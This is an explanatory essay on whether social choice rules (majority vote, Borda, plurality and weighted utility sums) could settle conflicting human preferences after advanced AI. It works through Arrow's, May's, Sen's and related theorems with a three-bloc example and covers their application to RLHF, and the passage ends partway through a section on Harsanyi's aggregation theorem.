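# Combining conflicting human preferences: whether simple aggregation rules can settle a peaceful order after advanced AI

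## What it means to combine preferences into a settlement

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' separate votes, preferences or judgements into one collective decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France with rival ideas about how to count votes, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern mathematical form in 1951. Its results bear on elections, juries and welfare policy. AI researchers have recently taken it up too, because the people whose wishes an AI system is meant to follow want different things.

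The difficulty would grow as AI systems became more powerful. Many political quarrels now end because one side's plan is impossible or too expensive. If AI could carry out nearly any decision humanity made, from abolishing a disease to redrawing every border or dividing up the resources of the solar system, few quarrels would end that way. People would still want incompatible things, and someone would have to say how to turn billions of wishes into one decision. The obvious candidate is a simple formula, such as holding a vote or adding up everyone's satisfaction, with machines carrying out the result. It is much less clear that people would keep to that result without fighting.

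Such conflicts arise even in small groups. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (Geoffrey Miller, 2022) describes a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and a battlefield adviser that serves a lieutenant and sergeants with different career plans, families and appetites for risk. One reader replied that the world could still improve in ways almost everyone would welcome, such as saving someone who is dying of cancer. Miller agreed in principle but was doubtful in practice. He wrote that people cannot even agree on serious public funding for longevity research, and that billions of them regard death as natural and good. Any sensible rule gives the same answer where everybody agrees, so the choice of rule matters only where people disagree.

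Developers of language models already merge conflicting preferences, usually without thinking of it as a political act. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. The developers fit a scoring function to those marks and train the model to score highly on it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one correct answer. If the raters hold different values, the scoring function becomes a collective preference, and the training procedure hides the trade-offs inside it. The raters also have little say over the rest of the design. According to Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, a small number of people typically make the consequential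 choices centrally.

Whoever controlled the most capable AI system could impose their own values instead of combining everyone's preferences. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) argues for giving everyone's values a say, partly to hedge against the risk that a single moral theory in full control would be wrong and destroy everything of value.

### Options, preferences and rules

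An option is one of the things a group could choose. For a settlement after advanced AI, an option would be a full account of who governs what, who owns what and who makes later decisions.

Ordinal preferences only rank options, such as Y first, then Z, then X. Cardinal preferences also show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Someone with utilities of 10 for Y, 9 for Z and 0 for X would hardly mind getting Z instead of Y, but would mind getting X very much. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are conventions, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If W is a person's utility function, then aW + b, with a above zero, represents the same preferences. Cardinal preferences alone therefore do not justify treating one person's 10 as equal to another's.

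Weighing one person's gain against another's requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about which gain is larger. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The economist Amartya Sen thought that a planner who ranks whole states of society may need such comparisons, because people's preference rankings alone contain too little information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, comparisons are harder to justify if utility is a feeling, which only the person who has it can experience, than if it is the satisfaction of desires or the possession of certain goods.

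An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that takes each person's preferences and returns one collective choice or ranking. It amounts to a table with a row for every possible combination of preferences and a result at the end of each row. The number of possible tables grows quickly as people or options are added. Three people choosing between two options, with no abstentions, can vote in eight ways. Each of those eight rows can end in one option, the other or a tie, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are absurd, so theorists state conditions that a decent rule should meet and then work out which rules, if any, meet them.

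Simple aggregation means applying one rule, once, to preferences as given, with no negotiation, revision or veto. In real legislatures, members trade concessions and change their minds in debate, and courts or second chambers can block them. Simple aggregation is appealing with advanced AI because a system could collect billions of rankings and compute the answer without anyone having to persuade anyone else.

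An order of peace, as used here, is a settlement of rights, resources and decision procedures that every party able to wreck it prefers to fighting. Support from 90% of the world is therefore insufficient if the other 10% have enough weapons, computing power or territory to wreck it. A party can detest the settlement and still prefer it to war. The definition does not require the settlement to protect people too weak to wreck it, so an order of peace can be unjust.

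With these terms in hand, one can put a rule to three tests, and a rule may pass one while failing another.

- **Coherence.** The rule makes no contradictory choices. A group that picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X has failed.
- **Fairness.** The rule ignores nobody and lets nobody dominate. A very weak part of this is the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective choice must do so too.
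- **Stability.** Those who lose under the rule still comply.

A dictatorship is coherent, because the group's ranking is just the dictator's, but it is unfair. An equal vote may be fair but unstable if a well-armed minority loses. A mathematician can check whether a rule is coherent, and whether it meets most versions of fairness, by examining the table of inputs and verdicts. Judging stability requires facts outside the table, especially what the losers could get by refusing to comply.

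### Why a majority vote looks sufficient

With only two options, a majority vote can seem sufficient, and in 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May gave a precise reason for thinking so. He set four conditions for a voting rule. Universal domain requires a result for every possible combination of votes. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if people swap votes. Neutrality requires the result to switch if every voter switches sides. Positive responsiveness requires that when some voters move towards an option and nobody else moves, the result never shifts away from that option, and an existing tie breaks in its favour. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. With three voters, for example, there are 6,561 possible rules, and the other 6,560 each fail at least one condition.

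The reasoning is short. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. Take an electorate that splits evenly. If everybody switched sides the count would be the same as before, so the result would have to stay put; by neutrality it would also have to reverse; and only a tie can do both. Now let one voter cross over. Positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of the side that gained the vote, and more defections in the same direction cannot undo that. (An odd number of voters needs a slightly different argument, with the same conclusion.)

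May's theorem also helps to classify alternatives to majority rule by the conditions they violate. Dictatorship violates anonymity, as does giving some people more votes than others. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any change violates neutrality because it favours the existing arrangement. There can be good reasons for such a bias, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial, and someone designing a peace might well want one too.

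May's conditions don't account for how much anyone cares. Suppose 51 people mildly prefer one option and 49 would lose their homes under it. Majority rule gives the same result as it would if all 100 had equal stakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, total utility is highest under a weighted majority vote in which each person's weight is proportional to what they stand to gain or lose. Unlike majority rule, this procedure requires interpersonal comparisons of what is at stake.

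### Three blocs and three winners

Adding a third option creates a different problem. Suppose a population made up of three blocs must choose among three complete settlements, X, Y and Z, and everyone within a bloc has the same preferences. Assume for now that utilities are comparable between people.

| Bloc | Share of people | Ranking | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
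| 1 | 40% | X, Y, Z | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 35% | Y, Z, X | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 25% | Z, X, Y | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Blocs 1 and 3 care mainly about getting their first choice. Bloc 2 likes Z nearly as much as Y and strongly dislikes X. The Pareto condition does not rule out any settlement, because each is some bloc's favourite and so none is worse than another for every bloc.

After May's theorem, the natural next step is to hold a majority vote on each pair of settlements. Blocs 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, so X beats Y by 65 to 35. Blocs 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, so Y beats Z by 75 to 25. But Blocs 2 and 3 prefer Z to X, so Z beats X by 60 to 40. Each bloc's ranking is consistent, yet the majority preferences form a cycle in which no option beats all the others. Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and it is now called a Condorcet cycle. Majority rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions for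 two options, but it can fail to produce a coherent ranking once there is a third.

Cycles would be probable in a large electorate if every combination of rankings were equally likely. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. The three blocs are a constructed example of what can go wrong, and they don't show how likely it is.

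Several familiar rules avoid the cycle and always produce a winner, barring exact ties. Plurality, the rule in many national elections, counts only first choices. X wins with 40%, against 35% for Y and 25% for Z, although 60% of the people prefer Z to X.

The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking. It gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, then adds the points across voters. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Per hundred people, Y wins with 110 points, 70 from Bloc 2 and 40 from Bloc 1. X gets 105, with 80 from Bloc 1 and 25 from Bloc 3, and Z gets 85, with 50 from Bloc 3 and 35 from Bloc 2. Some versions award three, two and one points instead, which would add 100 to every total without changing the result.

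An option's Borda score is also the number of votes it receives across all its pairwise contests. Y has 35 votes against X and 75 against Z, which again makes 110. So the score measures how an option does on average against the others. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and Y has that breadth, since 75% of the people rank it first or second. They also set out a proof that the standard way of fitting the scoring function in RLHF ranks a model's answers by their Borda scores, even if the developer didn't intend to use Borda's rule. The proof assumes the ideal conditions of unlimited comparisons and a score that can vary freely for each answer.

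Plurality and Borda both work from ordinal preferences. Adding up utilities, with each bloc weighted by its size, brings in the strengths:

- X: 40 × 10 + 35 × 0 + 25 × 2 = 450
- Y: 40 × 2 + 35 × 10 + 25 × 0 = 430
- Z: 40 × 0 + 35 × 9 + 25 × 10 = 565

Z wins comfortably, although it came last under both of the other rules. Most of the difference comes from the 9 that Bloc 2 gives Z. If Bloc 2 had given Z a 3 instead, nobody's ranking would have changed, and plurality and Borda would have given the same results, but Z's total would have dropped to 355 and X would have won.

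| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices, %) | 40 | 35 | 25 | X |
| Borda count (points) | 105 | 110 | 85 | Y |
| Size-weighted sum of utilities | 450 | 430 | 565 | Z |

Adding up utilities can give a different result from majority rule even when there are only two options. Between Y and Z, 75% of the people choose Y, but Bloc 1 gains only 2 from having Y instead of Z and Bloc 2 only 1, while Bloc 3 loses 10. Weighted by bloc size, the gains total 115 and the losses 250. Total utility is therefore higher under Z, even though May's argument favors Y.

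Each of the three rules works as intended, applying the same formula to every person and returning a definite winner from the same facts. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* concludes that choosing a rule is itself a value judgement. Here, choosing a rule also means choosing a settlement. If the blocs can foresee the results, Bloc 1 will argue for plurality, Bloc 2 for Borda and Bloc 3 for the sum. A majority vote on which rule to use would not help, because the blocs would rank the rules exactly as they rank the settlements, producing the same cycle: plurality beats Borda 65 to 35, Borda beats the sum 75 to 25, and the sum beats plurality 60 to 40.

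The test of stability also remains open. Every possible winner leaves one bloc with a utility of zero: Bloc 2 under X, Bloc 3 under Y, and Bloc 1 under Z. Whether that bloc accepts its loss depends on what it expects from a fight, which neither the rankings nor the utilities in the table show.

People disagree about how to combine conflicting preferences. Some conclude that no voting rule is good enough, because Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions. Others think a weighted sum is enough if we can measure how strongly people care and compare that strength between people. Many computer scientists think a better voting rule will do. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), for example, argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that social choice theory should guide whose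 feedback developers collect and how they combine it. Bargaining theorists would have the parties negotiate from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to combine, because people's values shift with context and discussion, and because a decision also needs deliberation and legitimacy.

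## The view that no voting rule is good enough

Plurality, the Borda count and the sum of utilities each gave the three blocs a different settlement. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule working from rankings can be fully satisfactory. Other theorists later proved similar results about dishonest voters, personal rights and votes on many issues at once. The political scientist William Riker drew the harshest conclusion in 1982, when he argued that the result of a vote depends so heavily on the rule and the agenda that nobody can call it the will of the people. If he was right, an AI system that computed humanity's collective choice would really be carrying out the wishes of whoever picked the formula.

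### Arrow's theorem

The rules Arrow studied take everyone's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the whole group. He asked five things of them:

- Unrestricted domain: May's universal domain, applied to rankings.
- Transitive result: if the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- The Pareto condition: the group respects any unanimous preference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
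- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Non-dictatorship is a very weak condition, since a rule that lets two people together decide everything satisfies it.

Independence is the least obvious of the five conditions, and the Borda count violates it. Among the three blocs, Y beats X by 110 points to 105. If Z is removed, a Borda count on the two remaining settlements is the same as a majority vote, and X wins 65 to 35, even though Z was in last place and nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Arrow's condition strictly concerns changes in how voters rank Z, not its removal, but the Borda count fails that test too. If Bloc 2 changed its ranking to Y, X, Z, every bloc would still rank X and Y in the same order as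 before, yet X would now beat Y by 140 points to 110.

Plurality has the same weakness. X wins with 40% of first choices, but if Y drops out, Bloc 2 moves to Z, and Z beats X by 60 to 40.

In a peace negotiation this matters because someone has to draw up the list of options. If adding or deleting a hopeless proposal can change the winner, the parties will fight over the list. Defenders of Borda answer that the third option provides useful information, which a rule that satisfies independence cannot use. For example, Bloc 2 ranks Z between Y and X, which is some evidence that it prefers Y to X by a wide margin, and its utilities (10 for Y, 9 for Z and 0 for X) confirm this.

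### How the proof works

The proof uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the group does too, whatever everyone else wants. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is a decisive coalition. The proof then shows that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition. Repeating this step leads to a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

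A coalition that can decide one pair of options against everyone else's opposition can decide every pair. Suppose the group ranks X above Y whenever all the coalition's members do and everyone else ranks Y above X. Now suppose the members rank the options X, Y, Z, while everyone else puts Y first and ranks X and Z in any order. The group ranks X above Y because the coalition decides that pair, and Y above Z because everyone prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it ranks X above Z. The others could have ranked X and Z either way, and by independence the position of Y doesn't affect how the group ranks that pair. So the coalition can get X ranked above Z whatever everyone else prefers. Repeating the argument with other options shows that it can do the same for every pair.

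The three blocs' rankings show why a decisive coalition shrinks. If Blocs 1 and 3 are decisive together, the group ranks X above Y, because both blocs do. If the group also ranks X above Z, Bloc 1 has got its way alone, because Blocs 2 and 3 both prefer Z to X. If the group does not rank X above Z, then Z is at least level with X and therefore above Y. Bloc 3 has then got its way alone, because Blocs 1 and 2 both prefer Y to Z. Either way, one bloc has prevailed on one pair against everybody else, and its power spreads to every pair. The argument can then be repeated by splitting that bloc in two and giving the same three rankings to its two halves and the rest of the population. Unrestricted domain allows the proof to assign these rankings.

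Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking does not avoid the problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* mentions a similar theorem for that case. The cycle among the three blocs shows why. Whichever settlement wins, a majority prefers one of the other two. If the third were removed, any rule that follows the majority when two options remain would switch to the one the majority prefers. The winner under such a rule therefore depends on whether a losing option is available.

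### What it costs to give up a condition

Because the proof uses all five conditions, giving up any one of them reopens the search. The costs differ a good deal.

The economist Duncan Black gave up the condition of unrestricted domain in 1948 by assuming that preferences are single-peaked. McCune and Wilson (2026) explain in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* that, under this assumption, voters agree on the candidates' order from left to right, and each voter's ranking respects that order. In either direction from their favourite, voters like candidates less the further away they are. Black showed that majority preferences then never form a cycle (leaving ties aside), and that the median voter's favourite beats every other candidate.

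With three options, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle one last. The three blocs' preferences are not single-peaked, since each settlement is some bloc's last choice. If Bloc 3 ranked the settlements Z, Y, X instead of Z, X, Y, they would be single-peaked with Y in the middle, and Y would beat X by 60 to 40 and Z by 75 to 25. But Black's result applies only if humanity's disagreements lie along a single line, and whoever designs the rule can't control whether they do.

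Another option is to require transitivity only of the group's strict preferences, and not of its ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, a set of people who decide whenever they all agree and who can each veto what they dislike. The oligarchy may include everyone, in which case the rule amounts to unanimity. This has some appeal for a peace settlement, because parties able to wreck it already hold a kind of veto. But the group would often decide nothing. There are no two settlements that all three blocs rank the same way, so all three settlements would tie.

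Another option is to decide by lottery. The simplest lottery draws one person at random and adopts that person's ranking, which gives X a 40% chance, Y 35% and Z 25%. Everyone has equal influence before the draw, but one person's ranking then settles the future of the world permanently, and a bloc left with a utility of zero has a strong reason to demand another draw. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a proof that a more refined lottery, the maximal lottery, is the only rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions when they are restated for probabilities.

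Finally, a rule can use more than rankings. If utilities are comparable between people, adding them up meets the independence condition, because the totals of 450 for X and 430 for Y stay the same whatever anyone thinks of Z. Arrow later accepted that his theorem does not cover such rules, and the economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should want a weighted sum. The drawback is that these rules depend on comparing utilities between people.

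A common shortcut is to have each person score their best option 10 and their worst 0. This brings back the old problem. If X drops out, Bloc 1 must raise Y from 2 to 10, and Bloc 2 must lower Z from 9 to 0. Y would then beat Z by 750 to 250, although Z beat Y by 565 to 430 while X was available.

### Voters who misreport

Everything so far assumes that people report their preferences honestly. In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, unless a voting rule is a dictatorship, someone can sometimes get a better result by lying. This holds for any rule that picks one winner without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking.

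Under the Borda count, Bloc 3 is in such a situation. If everyone is honest, Y wins and Bloc 3 gets its worst outcome. If Bloc 3 reports X, Z, Y instead of its true ranking of Z, X, Y, then X wins with 130 points, while Y has 110 and Z has 60. Bloc 3 prefers this outcome because it ranks X above Y.

Bloc 2 now faces its worst outcome and cannot prevent it alone. It already gives Y as many points as it can, and switching its first place to Z would raise Z to only 95 points. But it could agree with Bloc 3 beforehand to report Z, Y, X if Bloc 3 goes back to its honest ranking. Z would then win with 120 points, against 105 for X and 75 for Y. Bloc 2 would get a utility of 9 instead of 0, and Bloc 3 would get 10 instead of 2. Because the count would reflect this bargain, an observer could learn little from it about what Bloc 2 really wanted.

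Collecting utilities does not remove the temptation to misreport preferences. Under the size-weighted sum, Z wins with 565 and Bloc 1 gets nothing. If Bloc 1 claims that Y is worth 6 to it when the true value is 2, Y's total rises to 590 and Y wins.

Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives is a real example. The state used ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to the next candidate on each ballot. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, reconstructed the ballots. Nick Begich, a Republican, would have beaten each of his rivals head to head, but he had the fewest first choices and was eliminated first. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, then beat Sarah Palin, the other Republican. About 34,000 voters had ranked Palin first, Begich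 second and Peltola last. If 5,400 of them had insincerely ranked Begich first, he would have won, giving them their second choice instead of their third. He would also have won if Palin, who lost, had not run.

Those voters could see their mistake only afterwards. Lying effectively about one's preferences requires a good forecast of how others will vote, and a single person among billions has almost no reason to bother. An organised bloc that can read the polls has much more reason to try. The stakes would also be far higher in a vote on a permanent settlement than in a House race.

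The ways out resemble those for Arrow's theorem. With single-peaked preferences, people can report their favourite point on the line and the rule can choose the median. Someone to the left of the median can move it only by claiming to be on its right, which pulls the result further from what they want. Drawing one person's ranking at random also makes lying pointless, since a ballot counts only if it is drawn. Cutting the list to two options also works, because a majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, but then whoever chooses the two holds the real power.

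### Rights and unanimous wishes

Most people would want a settlement to leave some matters to the individuals or communities they concern. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even a small amount of this protection can conflict with the Pareto condition. No rule that accepts every possible combination of individual rankings can satisfy that condition and also give at least two people each the final say over one pair of options.

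His example involved a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel, and two men, one prudish and one lewd. Either the prude reads the book, or the lewd man does, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

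If people decide what they read, the prude's preference settles the choice between him reading the book and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. Likewise, the lewd man's preference makes his reading it better than nobody reading it. Yet both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. These three judgements form a cycle, so whichever option the rule picks, it overrides somebody's right or a unanimous preference. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, points out that Sen's proof needs neither transitivity nor independence, so giving up those conditions does not help.

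Both men care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. Two countries could be in the same position if each wants to govern itself but cares even more about what the other permits. One way out is to ignore meddlesome preferences, but that sometimes means overruling what everyone wants. Another is to give up the rights, but that leaves private life open to collective decision. The two men could also trade, with the prude agreeing to read the book if the lewd man leaves it alone. Both would be happier than if each exercised his right. But a trade is a negotiation, which simple aggregation excludes, and someone would have to check that the prude read the book.

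### Majority votes that can lead almost anywhere

In Black's model, where the options lie on a single line, majority rule has a stable winner. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey analysed choices with more than one dimension, such as a tax rate and a level of military spending. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Unless the ideal points are exceptionally symmetrical, no point beats all the others. McKelvey showed that majority preferences then cycle through practically all the points, so a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

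Dividing a resource is a simpler case. Suppose the three blocs have 100 units to divide and start with shares proportional to their sizes. Any two blocs form a majority, and each bloc votes for any proposal that would increase its share.

| Proposal | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 35 | 25 | |
| First vote | 50 | 50 | 0 | Blocs 1 and 2 (75%) |
| Second vote | 60 | 0 | 40 | Blocs 1 and 3 (65%) |
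| Third vote | 0 | 20 | 80 | Blocs 2 and 3 (60%) |
| Fourth vote | 10 | 90 | 0 | Blocs 1 and 2 (75%) |
| Fifth vote | 11 | 0 | 5 | Blocs 1 and 3 (65%) |

The last proposal discards 84 units, and every bloc ends up with less than it had at the start. Whoever chose the order of the proposals determined this outcome, even though each one passed with a clear majority.

Voters who could see where the series of votes was heading would stop it, and real assemblies limit the danger by taking issues one at a time or closing the agenda after a certain number of votes. Those limits give power to whoever writes the procedure. Simple aggregation avoids the series because it holds only one vote. But a majority would prefer some other division to whichever one it produces, and the members of that majority will know this.

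### Versions of the theorems for AI

Several researchers have applied these results to the training of AI systems. In an early example, Mishra treated the people who rate a model's answers as voters and the answers as options. He concluded that no democratic version of RLHF can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions or respect the private preferences of more than one rater. The theorems apply here for the same reasons as in any other vote, and the argument doesn't depend on how developers train a model.

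Mishra also claimed more than Sen's theorem supports when he wrote that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen showed that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict, but many others do not. Mishra's own example, which causes no conflict, has two raters and three possible statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. One rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Giving each rater the say that Mishra grants them puts "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. The raters agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist", and this order respects that. Mishra's practical advice does not depend on the example. He asked developers to publish the voting rule they use and to build models for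 particular groups instead of one model for everybody.

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider groups that each judge an action acceptable or unacceptable. They define universal moral alignment as a policy that takes only actions acceptable to every group, and argue that moral disagreement makes it impossible. This follows almost directly from the definition, because no policy can choose a universally acceptable action if none exists. Their stated assumption is also too weak for the conclusion. They assume only that one group accepts some action that another rejects, but both might still accept a different action.

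Their more informative result concerns a policy that gives each of N groups' favourite actions an equal chance. If each group rates its own favourite at 1 and every other group's at a low value ε, the average rating is ε + (1 − ε)/N, which falls towards ε as the number of groups grows. If ε is 0.1 and every group requires at least 0.5, the policy fails every group once there are three. Habib and colleagues say that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leads to this equal mixture, but that theorem concerns lying about preferences under rules that don't use chance. A policy that always took one group's favourite action would suit that group perfectly. So their formula measures how much groups lose under the equal mixture, and it does not rule out other policies.

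In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask whether a scoring function like the one in RLHF can match the raters' majority preferences, so that whenever most raters prefer one answer to another, it has the higher score. They prove that this is possible exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No scores can match that cycle, because A would need a higher score than itself. This is Condorcet's discovery in a new setting. RLHF still produces a ranking when there is a cycle, but the ranking must go against the majority on at least one pair.

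Liu and colleagues' new contribution is to calculate how likely cycles are. If at least three raters each rank n answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it quickly approaches certainty as n grows. They also prove this for raters who lean towards some answers, provided that the most attractive answer is at most a fixed number of times as attractive as the least.

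A cycle among some of the answers need not matter, because another answer may still beat all the rest. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. In their models, however, the chance that any answer beats all the others also shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three raters, it falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. The models assume that every rater has at least some fixed chance of ranking any answer above any other, even a much better one. Real raters who can all see that one answer is correct and another is gibberish will agree far more often, so the proofs do not establish how common cycles are in real training data.

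In a single sentence of an earlier paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) doubted that Arrow's theorem would bind AI. He wrote that the theorem results from treating people's preferences as incomparable and from requiring incentive compatibility, meaning that people must have no reason to lie, and that these constraints might not apply to AI systems.

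Eckersley was right that Arrow's theorem would no longer apply if preferences could be compared between people. A system that could measure how strongly people feel would have far more information than a ballot provides. But measuring each person more accurately would not show how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's. Incentive compatibility belongs to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, not to Arrow's conditions, and there Eckersley's point has some merit. If a system learned what people want by observing them instead of asking, lying on a ballot would achieve nothing, although people who knew it was watching could still act to mislead it.

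Eckersley was more worried by theorems in population ethics, which hold even when everyone's welfare is known and comparable. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, for example, proved that every complete ranking of possible populations has at least one of six unpleasant implications. One is that for any very happy population there is a better one made up of vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living. A settlement that decided how many people will ever exist would face this problem even if nobody disagreed about anything else. Eckersley proposed that AI systems remain explicitly uncertain about such rankings.

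### How often cycles occur

Arrow said of voting systems, "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." When one option beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), a rule can choose it, and removing a losing option will not change the result. So how much Arrow's theorem matters in practice depends partly on how often no such option exists.

If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would have a cycle about 8.8% of the time, and more often with more options. Cycles are much rarer in actual elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) checked nearly 2,000 ranked elections and a large archive of online polls.

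| Data | Contests | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections, mostly for public office, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections, mainly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on an internet voting service | 22,309 | about 26% |

Both American cycles were very close. In a Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, three candidates beat each other in a circle by 225, 73 and 15 votes. In an Oakland school board race the margins were 557, 299 and 46.

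Graham-Squire and McCune's data contain only American races in which no candidate had more than half of the first choices. They report that an earlier check of 147 of these races found just one with no Condorcet winner. Races with a first-choice majority cannot have a cycle, so including many of them could have made cycles look rarer than they are in close races.

Opinion surveys give similar results. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any of 253 electoral polls from 59 countries. Cycles do occasionally appear in large electorates, though. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports one in a poll that asked Danes whom they preferred as prime minister.

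The internet polls look much worse, but they are unlike national elections. Those with a Condorcet winner had on average nine options and only 33 ballots. With so few ballots, some of the polls without a Condorcet winner may have had ties instead of cycles. Cycles also seem to be much rarer when more people vote. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found them in 17% of an earlier batch of polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300.

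How often a Condorcet winner exists also seems to depend on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) draws on sources including Formula 1 seasons, the Tour de France and rankings of cities. In that collection, 86% of the contests had an outright Condorcet winner, and in another 8% at least one option tied with some others but lost to none. For the city rankings, the figures were 37% and 28%, so in about a third of them every option lost to at least one other.

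The election data are fairly reassuring about a vote among a few complete constitutions. Billions of people would take part, and if the constitutions differed mainly on one question, such as how much power to give a central authority, there would very probably be a Condorcet winner. But parties and nomination rules cut an election down to a handful of candidates before anyone votes, and nothing comparable would narrow the range of possible settlements. Election data are also a poor guide to votes on how to divide something. If people are voting on how to divide the solar system, each votes for the larger share, and no single bloc has a majority, then a cycle is certain, because for any division some majority could take what the others have and split it.

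## The view that a weighted sum is enough

Majority votes on how to divide something form cycles because each vote records who gains and who loses, but not how much. Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total well-being, would record the amounts and add them up. Arrow's theorem does not apply to such sums, and they cannot form a cycle, because if Z's total is above X's and X's is above Y's, then Z's is above Y's.

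Supporters of the weighted sum also see it as common sense. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a Mozart concert ticket he cannot use. He would want to know which of his friends would enjoy it most, and voters and officials ask the same kind of question when they decide who should get public help.

Answering the question requires comparing preferences between people, though. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney applied conditions modelled on Arrow's to cardinal utilities instead of rankings. He obtained a group utility function that worked, where Arrow had found an impossibility, but it explicitly required someone to make these comparisons.

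### Measuring strength of preference

Choices between gambles can show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

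Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) used the economist Jacob Marschak's version of the conditions. The person must be able to rank all gambles. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R must be exactly as good as Q. Swapping one prize in a gamble for another that the person likes equally must not make the gamble better or worse.

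Bloc 2's utilities of 10 for Y, 9 for Z and 0 for X would then mean that it is indifferent between Z for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of Y and a 10% chance of X. Bloc 1 assigns Y a utility of only 2, so it would swap Y for any gamble between X and Z with more than a 20% chance of X.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
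- Society's preferences between gambles meet them too.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. If at least one person prefers a gamble and nobody prefers the alternative, society prefers it as well.

It follows that society's utility function W is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + k

The weights a₁ to aₙ are positive, and k is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

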